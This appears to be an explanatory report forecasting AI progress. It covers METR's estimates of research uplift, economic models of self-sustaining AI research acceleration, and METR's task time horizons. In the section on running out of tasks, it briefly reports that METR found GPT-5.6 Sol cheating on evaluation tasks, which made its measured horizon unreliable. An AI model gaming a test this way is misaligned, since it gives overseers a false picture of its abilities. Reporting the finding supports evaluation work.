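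Developing better algorithms takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes the two are equally important, so research output is proportional to the square root of each. If compute stays fixed, researchers must do 2.8², or about 8, times as much work to make algorithmic progress 2.8 times as fast. The next table shows the same calculation for METR's different estimates, with 80% of each acceleration credited to AI.

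| Estimate of acceleration | Speed of progress from AI alone | Speed of algorithmic progress | Research uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest analysis) | 1.08 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.32 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 1.72 | 2.3 | 5.3 |
| 2.9 (highest analysis) | 2.52 | 3.8 | 14 |

The figures in the last column depend heavily on the assumption about experiments. The main estimate implies an uplift of 3.5 if researchers' work accounts for two-thirds of research output and compute for one-third, and 12 if those shares are reversed. Cotra settles on roughly tenfold, partly because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each further improvement takes more work. She notes that this is close to the twelvefold uplift in the Slack polls, but METR gave those polls little weight because respondents had hardly thought about their answers.

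Estimates from outside Anthropic had been far lower. Shortly before Mythos Preview was announced in April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated in *My picture of the present in AI* that AI was making research engineering at Anthropic and OpenAI about 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 times at the start of the year. Even if all research had sped up that much, capability progress would be only 1.15 times as fast by Cotra's method. Greenblatt expected 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

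Greenblatt may have been too cautious in April, and Anthropic's researchers may have sped up several-fold by October as they learned to use much stronger models. If not, either AI has caused less of the acceleration than METR believes, or the acceleration is closer to the 1.4 that METR found for all developers, which would require a research uplift of only about 2.5.

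## Could automated AI research make progress accelerate on its own?

In October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, with people still choosing the goals. If AI takes over more of the research, better models could do better research, which would produce still better models. Progress might then keep speeding up without more researchers or chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this a self-sustaining acceleration. It could fit a decade of progress into a year or two, so forecasters who expect it usually give much earlier dates for AGI than those who don't. But full automation of AI research would not guarantee it, because every advance uses up an idea and the next one may be harder to find.

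### When the loop sustains itself

Let A be software efficiency, meaning how much capability developers get from a given amount of compute, and let R be the total research effort that goes into improving it. A standard model from the economics of innovation is:

growth rate of A = c R^p A^(-q)

Here c is a constant. The exponent p sets how much extra effort speeds up progress. If p is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace. If p is lower, the pace less than doubles because some of the extra researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent q sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If q is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the pace that the same effort produces.

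Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(p-q), so progress speeds up if p is greater than q and slows if q is greater than p.

The table shows what happens over ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain, when p is 1. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is about the current rate according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

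| q | Each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 19% shorter | 3 weeks | 21 months |
| 1.0 | Same length | 4.5 months | 45 months |
| 1.3 | 23% longer | 29 months | 136 months |

With q at 0.7, the equation gives infinitely many doublings within 24 months. Nobody expects that, since software must eventually run into physical limits, but progress could be extremely fast for a while before then. With q at 1.3, the same thousandfold gain takes more than eleven years.

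### What researchers know about the ratio

The loop speeds up if the ratio p/q is above 1. Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, take their estimates of this ratio from Ho and Whitfill's study of three areas of AI research. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. At the average values, full automation would make progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. But the 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last is entirely above 1, so the other two allow for a loop that fades.

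The average values are p = 1.40 and q = 1.01. A p above 1 is odd, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. But this makes little difference to the result. If p is set to 1 and the ratio of p to q stays the same, q is 0.72 and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17.

The data are a bigger problem. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting paper authors, which is a crude proxy. Compute also grew fast in the same years, and some of the progress they credit to researchers may have needed it, which would make the ratio too high. But most estimates leave out gains from later training and agent software, which would make the ratio too low. Economists have mostly tested the equation on fields that improve by a few percent a year, so it may not hold for a workforce that multiplies within months.

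Ideas get harder to find in almost every field, as sceptics often point out, but whether progress accelerates depends on how quickly this happens. Chip capacity doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, or about 21 times in total. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that research productivity in the industry fell eighteenfold over that period, so keeping up the pace took 18 times the effort, or just over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore still produced about five doublings of capacity. This ratio would be lower for researchers alone, because the effort includes spending on equipment, but a field can get much harder and still have a ratio far above 1.

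More recently, Smith (2026) reported in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found each unit of AI progress costing more than the last. Costs would rise with any q above zero, so this finding does not show whether the ratio is above or below 1 either.

Ege Erdil, who is sceptical of an early intelligence explosion, has also studied the ratio. According to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), he and his co-authors concluded in 2024 that returns to research might be high enough for runaway growth, though the evidence was mixed. That conclusion leaves more room for an explosion than his forecast suggests.

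### Could a shortage of chips stop the loop?

So far the equation leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments. To include them, let research effort depend on labour, L, and experimental compute, K:

R = (0.5 L^s + 0.5 K^s)^(1/s)

Both L and K start at 1. The number s describes how easily labour can replace compute. If s is well below zero, extra researchers mostly wait for chips. If it is above zero, they can make up for a shortage of chips by choosing experiments more carefully. The table shows how much research output rises when labour grows and compute stays fixed.

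| s | Labour doubles | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.25 | 1.39 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 0 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 0.61 | 1.47 | 4.6 | 330 | No limit |

The thousandfold column is plausible. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10^13 tokens a day. On one benchmark, agents used about 500,000 tokens for work that would take a person up to a day, so the chips could do the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. This assumes that AI as good as an expert needs no more computing power than today's models, and that none of the chips are used to serve customers. But even a small part of that capacity would equal a thousand times the few thousand researchers at a leading company.

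The first column shows why past data are of little help in estimating s. Doubling the workforce with the same chips raises output by between 33% and 47% in all four cases, and nobody can measure research output precisely enough to tell the cases apart. Companies also bought more chips as they hired, so there is hardly any record of what happens when labour grows alone. The cases differ greatly only for increases in labour that no company has yet tried.

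Whitfill and Wu looked for indirect evidence in company spending. They tested whether companies bought enough extra compute, as it got cheaper relative to salaries, to suggest that it could replace people. They had only 27 observations, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. One version of the analysis gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 (s = 0.61), which would let the loop run without a limit from compute. The other version counted how many experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models. The price of such an experiment had risen faster than salaries because the models kept growing. This version gave an estimate of −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that adding researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing.

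The data were also rough. Lacking better figures, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. A later estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues puts experiments at 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs at 10%. A wrong ratio would matter little if it had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

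Limited compute can stop the loop even without a hard cap. At s = 0, research output rises only with the square root of labour, so the loop speeds up only if p/2 is greater than q, meaning p/q is above 2. None of Ho and Whitfill's three central estimates is that high. Their figures come from years when labour and compute grew together, so they probably describe the return to both at once. If s is below zero, the loop must eventually fade unless ideas get easier to find as a field advances. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

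There are three good replies to the objection that limited compute would hold back automated research. Researchers may learn to predict what will work in a large model from experiments on small ones, which need much less compute, as they already do with scaling laws. Better models may also contribute more than extra copies would, since a thousand mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one brilliant one. If so, effective labour would rise faster than software efficiency. The supply of compute can also grow, because more capable AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips, but this is much slower than improving software because it requires building factories and data centres.

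### Time for training runs

Each round of the loop also takes time. In the first table, efficiency is doubling every three weeks by the end of the fast case, but a large training run can take three months or more, and AI researchers can't benefit from a better model until it exists. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time needed for one round the loop's generation time and shows that growth can head for infinity at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero.

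Progress could still accelerate greatly without ever becoming infinite. Suppose each generation takes three months, and four successive generations multiply efficiency by 2, 4, 8 and 16. Efficiency would then rise 1,024-fold in a year, which would be unprecedented. At today's pace, it rises about sixfold.

Developers may also be able to shorten each generation. They can repeatedly improve an existing model with further training instead of starting again, or use more efficient methods to reach the same capability with a shorter training run. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go. Ord expects that a period of faster-than-exponential growth would probably end when developers can't shorten the generations any further.

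### A burst that fades would still move the date

Debate tends to focus on whether an explosion is possible, but forecasters also need to know what happens if the feedback loop is too weak to cause one. Suppose automation multiplies research output by eight, which is about the gain from a thousand times the labour when s is −0.25, and a shortage of chips then prevents any further increase. With p at 1 and q at 0.7, progress starts at eight times today's pace and slows as ideas get harder to find. After about eight months it is back to today's pace, and efficiency has risen almost 20-fold. At today's pace, that gain would take 19 months.

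The burst therefore saves about eleven months. That matters a lot if AGI is expected in three years, but very little if it is expected in 2060. A forecaster who rejects the idea of an intelligence explosion may still have to allow for a short period of very rapid progress, which could be enough to reach AGI if developers are already close.

### How strong was the loop in mid-2026?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether AI already helps research enough for the loop to sustain itself. They multiplied three quantities, and the loop sustains itself if the product is above 1:

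1. The return to research, which is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Both seem to have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1.
2. The gain in capability from better algorithms. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
3. The gain in research productivity from each of those points, which is the least certain of the three.

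With a return of 1, the loop sustains itself only if the extra 4.5 points at least double research productivity, a gain of roughly 15% per point on a logarithmic scale. The actual gain was probably smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from Claude over about the same period. Even if that estimate is right, which the paper considers very unlikely, the gain is only about 9% per point. Doubling algorithmic efficiency would then raise research productivity about 1.5-fold, which is too little to sustain the loop.

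This result is fragile because it depends on the estimate of how fast algorithms improve. The threefold annual gain covers only pretraining, and the paper also lists estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold for the whole process of building a model. If research effort still triples each year, those estimates lower the required gain per point to about 13% and 7%, respectively. The sixfold estimate behind Chan's 4.5-month doubling time lowers it to about 9%, the same as the paper's estimate of the actual gain.

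In a July 2026 note about the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and "a first draft" (METR, 2026). They did not find overwhelming evidence for any of the proposed bottlenecks and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The paper adds that the gain per point has probably been rising, since GPT-5 helped researchers much more than GPT-2 did.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer and futurist, is more sceptical. He wrote in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, September 2026) that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He also refers to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, but by their figures the loop would have to be less than twice as strong. With their other values unchanged, a loop five to ten times too weak would mean that those 16 points made research only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive. This is much less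 than Anthropic's staff reported, but close to Ryan Greenblatt's estimates of the speed-up in research engineering at leading companies in early 2026. Someone who accepted the rest of the model but not the staff survey could therefore be as pessimistic as Naam.

Naam also argued that there was no sign of runaway acceleration, and that OpenAI's data showed AI automating only short pieces of research. METR's report on Anthropic, less than six weeks later, weakened the claim that nothing had changed, but Naam could fairly answer that a doubling is not runaway acceleration. A higher uplift also doesn't prove that the loop has become stronger, because the models have improved too. The loop strengthens only if each further point on the index raises productivity by a larger percentage than the last.

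### Two arguments for a fast acceleration

Cotra took METR's findings further than METR did, reasoning that if AI has already sped up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold, better models should speed them up more, which should bring better models sooner. She says that extrapolating this naively leads to superintelligence within a year, far earlier than most outside researchers had projected.

One more doubling in the pace of AI progress would not make superintelligence likely within a year. If the pace rose smoothly from two to four times its old level over the next year, that year would contain about 2.9 years of progress at the old rate. For superintelligence to arrive within a year, the doublings would therefore have to come faster and faster, or the gap between today's models and superintelligence would have to be much smaller than many people believe.

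As Cotra acknowledges, faster research also uses up easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. In the equation at the start of this section, a steady pace requires R^p to grow as fast as A^q. Suppose research effort tripled every year at the old pace. Keeping algorithmic progress at 2.8 times its old rate, which is roughly what doubling overall progress requires, would then need effort to grow by 3^2.8, or about 22-fold, every year. A tenfold uplift that stopped rising would not sustain that pace for long.

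Naam likewise argues that AI may have to keep getting better just to prevent a slowdown. He and Cotra agree on the mechanism but disagree about whether the uplift can grow quickly enough. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months, which gives Cotra's side some support. The figure shows how fast effective labour might grow, but it doesn't measure how much each extra agent achieved. Naam has since argued that large swarms of agents are less effective than many people believe, which would mean a low p.

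Patel bases his case on mathematics, where AI went from failing at school competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about two years. He expects similarly fast progress in AI research because developers can measure whether a new method works. He accepts that AI has not yet shown that it can ask deep questions or open up new fields. But he thinks this matters less in AI research than in mathematics, because AI companies mostly want methods that work and don't need to understand why they work.

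His example is the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Many researchers had seen the value of attention, its main component, before the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. A friend of his who researches AI thinks someone could have invented it two years earlier. If useful combinations of known ideas often go unnoticed for years, a tireless AI system that has read the whole research literature should find many of them. But these combinations are much easier to spot in hindsight, and someone still has to pay for the experiments that show which ones work.

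Patel expects AI to match the best human researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He thinks automated research would then produce as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

### Would better AI research lead to AGI?

A self-sustaining loop could improve some abilities faster than others. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which produce value in the rest of the economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones, so AI might become superhuman at optimising code and proving theorems while improving only slowly at jobs with vague goals. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) similarly argues that automating AI research is not sufficient for superintelligence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

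Patel answered a version of this objection from Cindy Wu, who said that turning a fuzzy goal into a measure nobody can game is most of the work of making AGI. He replied that some good measures already exist, such as loss on unseen text or the number of open mathematics problems a model can solve. He added that new methods tend to spread. Researchers designed the transformer for translation and first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and both proved useful far beyond those tasks. This is good evidence that narrow research can bring broad gains, but weaker evidence that the gains will cover skills that nobody has a way to measure, such as judging a film edit.

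A lack of good data could also hold capabilities back. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 essay by Erdil and two co-authors among the arguments for this view. In an experiment, Patel and a Princeton student compared public datasets and model architectures from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the improvement in pretraining than better architectures did. Patel doesn't see the need for better data as a barrier, because most of the gain came from better filtering and synthetic data, which AI researchers can produce without expertise in any other subject. His argument works well for text and code, but in biology new data may have to come from slow and expensive experiments.

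Even within AI research, progress may be uneven. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each take half of the compute, and AI improves only one of them. Even if that process came to need no compute at all, the total would fall only by half, and the acceleration would then end. Some parts of the work also have limited room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's potential can get only twice as fast. AI will probably help most where checking results takes little compute, as in making models run faster, and less with new architectures, which take a lot of compute to test. Progress could therefore come in spurts that stop whenever the remaining work is the kind AI does badly.

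### Which human skills must AI replace first?

If people still had to do 10% of the research and AI did the rest instantly, research could be at most ten times as fast. For it to be 100 times as fast, the human share would have to fall to 1%. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by separating efficiency gains, which let the same chips do more AI research, from capability gains, which reduce the share of tasks only people can do. In this model, the tasks depend on one another, so the weaker of the two gains determines whether an intelligence explosion happens, and efficiency gains won't help much if people still have to do the same tasks.

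The most important skill on that list is probably research judgment, sometimes called taste, which includes knowing which experiments are worth running. It matters so much because it saves compute. Suppose a company has enough chips for 100 large experiments a month, and one idea in 50 works. It would find two improvements a month, even with 100 times as many programmers. If better judgment meant that one idea in ten worked, the company would find ten improvements a month with the same chips. The ability to predict from a small experiment what will happen in a large model is nearly as important, because it saves compute in the same way.

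AI has made some progress on research judgment. Anthropic compared Claude's research choices with those of its human researchers, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models released in 2025. But choosing a sensible next step in an existing project is easier than choosing the project. AI also still falls short on execution. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

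Forecasts of when AI will have all these skills vary widely. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimates at least a 60% chance that AI will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. A simple eight-parameter model that Thomas Kwa published with METR in February 2026 predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032.

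Forecasters outside the companies have expected less acceleration. In a pilot survey that METR published in August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters 8%, that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The LEAP experts' median date for AGI is 2050, so they probably either disagree with Clark's forecast or doubt that automated AI research would quickly lead to AI that can do most other work.

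## How fast are autonomous agents improving?

An agent that could replace a researcher, or any other worker, would have to complete long tasks with little help. The best-known measure of this ability is METR's time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human would take, that an AI can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. The time horizon grew from two seconds in 2019 to about 16 hours in spring 2026. Many AGI forecasts start from that trend, so they depend on what the time horizon measures and whether its growth will last.

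### How METR measures a time horizon

In January 2026, METR adopted a set of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score. It first times skilled professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, as they attempt the tasks. According to *Review Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR paid its testers extra for speed or success, and an attempt failed if the tester gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran past eight hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, it counts as a two-hour task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR typically had about four attempts per task. For 29% of the tasks, it had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate.

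Agents then attempt the same tasks, six times each, and METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − b log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, a describes the model's ability, and b describes how sharply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% success rate the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is the t at which log₂(t) equals a/b.

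METR first estimated that GPT-5 could complete tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes with 50% success and tasks of 25 minutes with 80% success (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). These estimates imply a b of about 0.56, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a little over 40%. On this curve, GPT-5 has a 64% chance of completing a 70-minute task, a 36% chance for a task of four and a half hours, and a 24% chance for one of nine hours.

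The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, though people often take it to be the length of time an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person. Many small jobs also don't add up to a long task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

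### From two seconds to sixteen hours

The first three estimates in the table come from METR's original task set. The rest come from its larger 2026 set, which raised the estimate of GPT-5's horizon by 55%.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
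| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months for six years. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found the same rate for the whole period, but a doubling every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The horizon grows 3.3-fold a year if it doubles every seven months, eightfold if it doubles every four months, and about 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days.

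Part of the apparent speed-up comes from the new tasks, which steepened the trend by lowering the estimates for GPT-4 and raising those for recent models. On the old tasks, the doubling time was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024.

Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Frontier models crossed the easier stretch between GPT-4 and early 2025, so the scale probably also made progress in 2024 look faster than it was. But the pace held up on the harder part of the scale. Claude Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon is four doublings above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour, and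 Anthropic released them less than 14 months apart, which is a doubling every three and a half months.

### Running out of tasks

METR described the Mythos estimate as "the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks". According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and METR calls any estimate above 16 hours unreliable.

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated on tasks. Its estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. If time horizons double every four months, the gap between the lowest and highest estimates equals about a year and a half of progress.

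On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published an updated measurement that includes tasks that take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress is still exponential on tasks that a computer can check, but that models remain weaker where the work calls for judgment.

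### Extrapolating to a working year

A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 takes almost exactly seven doublings. The table's starting point is the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

| Doubling time | Time needed | 2,000-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 20 months | December 2027 |
| 4 months | 28 months | August 2028 |
| 7 months | 49 months | May 2030 |

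The wide interval around the starting horizon affects the forecast less than the choice of doubling time does. If the horizon doubles every four months, the wait would be 32 months from a true starting horizon of 8.5 hours and 21 months from one of 55 hours, a difference of 11 months. Switching from the four-month trend to the seven-month trend lengthens the wait by 21 months.

A horizon of 2,000 hours would mean an agent completes about half of the single projects that take one person a year. Most people spend their working year on many shorter tasks, so an agent with a much shorter horizon could in principle do a year's worth of their work. The extrapolation will be hard to check, because timing one person on one year-long project takes a year.

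### Why the trend might bend upward

The most direct reason to expect faster growth is that AI now helps to build its successors, and Cotra argues that this help may compound. Most of the data in the first table come from years when AI contributed little to research, so they would show little of this effect.

An AI that matched people at every task length would, by definition, have an infinite horizon relative to them, even if it failed at some long projects as people do. If such an AI ever arrives, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any steady exponential. An agent may also need fewer new skills to go from one-month to two-month tasks than from one-minute to two-minute tasks, since a month's work already includes planning, recovering from mistakes and keeping track of what has been done. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither establishes when growth would speed up, which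 could be at a horizon of a week or of ten years.

There is little evidence that growth has already become faster than exponential. METR compared several curves on models up to March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola. A commenter on tdo's page noted that a chart in *AI 2027* showed the 80% horizon reaching four hours by the end of 2025 if growth was faster than exponential. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6, two months after that date, was about one hour. Others had expected reinforcement learning alone to produce a jump. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalled reasonable arguments that the 50% horizon could have reached eight hours by August. GPT-5's had just been measured at a little over two hours, and he concluded that progress was somewhat faster than the historical rate but without very large jumps.

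### Why it might slow down

*METR Time Horizons*, an essay written soon after the January 2026 update, attributes the fast pace since 2024 to reinforcement learning and predicts that this pace will end when reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of compute spending. For illustration, if a company uses 1 unit of compute on reinforcement learning and 99 on everything else, increasing reinforcement learning tenfold raises total compute by 9%. The next tenfold increase raises the total by 83%, and the one after that makes it more than five times as large. Early gains therefore need little extra compute, but later ones can come only as fast as the whole compute budget grows.

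The essay's best guess was that growth would begin to slow in 2026 and return to the seven-month trend in 2027. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months until the end of 2026 and every seven months after that, it reaches a working year in November 2029. Models would also keep the gains from the faster period. Two years of doubling every three and a half months, instead of every seven, leaves the horizon about ten times as long.

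So far METR's results for checkable tasks don't show the slowdown, which counts against the first half of the prediction. The argument about budgets is still sound, though. If reinforcement learning gets more expensive to scale while AI makes researchers more productive, the two effects could roughly cancel and leave a straight trend line that neither side predicted.

### How reliable are agents on long tasks?

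Few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time. The time horizon is shorter at a higher success rate, and how much shorter depends on how failures occur.

Most of METR's published 80% horizons are much less than a third of the matching 50% horizons. A third is roughly what we would expect under the simplest assumption, that an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour of a task. An agent with a 50% horizon of H would then have a 0.5^(t/H) chance of finishing a task of length t. Setting this to 80% gives t = H × ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32 H.

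| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if every hour is equally risky | 80% horizon METR found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36 seconds | 12 seconds | 10 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes | 68 seconds | 37 seconds |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.5 hours | 4.7 hours | 63 minutes |

The pairs for GPT-3.5, o3 and GPT-5 come from the original task set. The figures for Opus 4.6 are METR's first estimates, made before it corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure.

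An agent's failures evidently depend a great deal on which task it gets, and are not spread evenly over the hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Keeping tasks short is therefore not enough to get high reliability, because some short tasks are also beyond the model. On long tasks, however, agents can do better than a constant hourly failure rate would predict. If the work of Opus 4.6 were a chain of independent one-hour steps, each with an 80% chance of success, it would finish a 14.5-hour task about 4% of the time. METR's estimate was 50%, so on many long tasks the agent must either be far more reliable at each step or notice its mistakes and fix them.

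An employer who can learn in advance which tasks an agent handles well may therefore get a success rate much higher than 80% on those tasks. Even a 50% success rate can be useful where failures are easy to spot and undo, as they often are in programming. A commenter on the essay contrasts this with moving a large ship, where a failed attempt is expensive whether or not anyone notices it.

The projected date is later if agents must succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%. The 80% horizon was 63 minutes in February 2026, so it needs about 11 doublings to reach 2,000 hours, or one working year. If it doubled every four months, it would get there in October 2029, 14 months later than the 50% extrapolation. But the 80% horizon may be growing more slowly than the 50% horizon. Between o3 and Opus 4.6, it doubled about every six months, while the 50% horizon doubled about every three. At six months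 per doubling, the 80% horizon would not reach a working year until mid-2031.

However, the widening gap may be mostly noise. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's method predicts unseen results better when every model has the same b in the logistic formula, which makes the ratio between the two horizons the same for all models. If a shared b is right, the handful of very long tasks has probably inflated the recent 50% estimates, as some METR staff suspected at the time, and the 16-hour estimate for Claude Mythos Preview may also be too high. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

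### Does the horizon mean what forecasters need it to mean?

The tasks cover only the kinds of work that AI companies have pushed hardest to improve. METR replies that it found similar exponential trends in other domains, though at different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. With exponential growth, even large differences may delay AGI only briefly. A field whose horizon is 100 times shorter is 6.6 doublings behind, which amounts to a little over two years if its horizon also doubles every four months. Matt Putz of METR expects trends to remain difficult to establish for work that nobody can score automatically.

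Automatic scoring overstates agents' ability even in software, where much of their code that passes the tests would fail human review. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) reports that converting benchmark scores into METR's units gives the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times his central estimate of about 12 minutes, which is based on OpenAI's internal data on real research tasks.

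Part of this gap comes from the conversion. To get from 63 minutes in February to 26.7 hours by September, the 80% horizon would have had to double every six weeks, a rate METR has never found over a comparable period. If it had doubled every four months, it would have reached about three and a half hours. That is still about 17 times OpenAI's figure, which supports Naam's main point that a horizon measured on clean tasks greatly overstates what the same agent can do with the tasks colleagues give it.

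The human times have a similar bias. METR's testers had never seen the code before, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours. Someone who knew the project might need a third of that, which would turn a 16-hour horizon into one of about five hours. If the ratio were the same for all tasks, it would delay any milestone by about six months, assuming the horizon doubles every four months, without changing the growth rate. But familiarity probably saves more time on long projects than on short ones, in which case the horizon, measured in the hours of someone who knows the project, has been growing more slowly than METR's chart suggests.

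The times for the longest tasks are also the least certain. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January set, and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included this uncertainty throughout the calculation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%, because METR's average leaves out the people who found a task hardest. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger testers. If it had, the long tasks are longer than they appear, and agents have been improving faster than the published trend.

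## Can agents that finish well-defined tasks do whole jobs?

METR's time-horizon tasks have a clear goal and a program that scores the result, but most jobs have neither. An employee has to notice what needs doing, decide what can wait and deal with customers who change their minds, and may not find out for months whether a decision was right. Forecasters call this messy work. Agents got better at it in 2026 but were still far worse at it than at programming.

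### Why messy work is hard to train for

Reinforcement learning suits programming because a coding agent can test a fix within minutes, and developers can run thousands of attempts at once. It is harder to tell whether a shop manager chose the right stock, because the choice affects profit over months, and so do the weather, the rent and nearby competitors.

Suppose luck makes yearly profit vary by about 20% from one shop to another, and a better strategy raises profit by 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, a developer would have to run about 250 shops with the new strategy and 250 with the old one for a year. That would test only one change in strategy, whereas a coding agent finds out after every attempt whether it succeeded.

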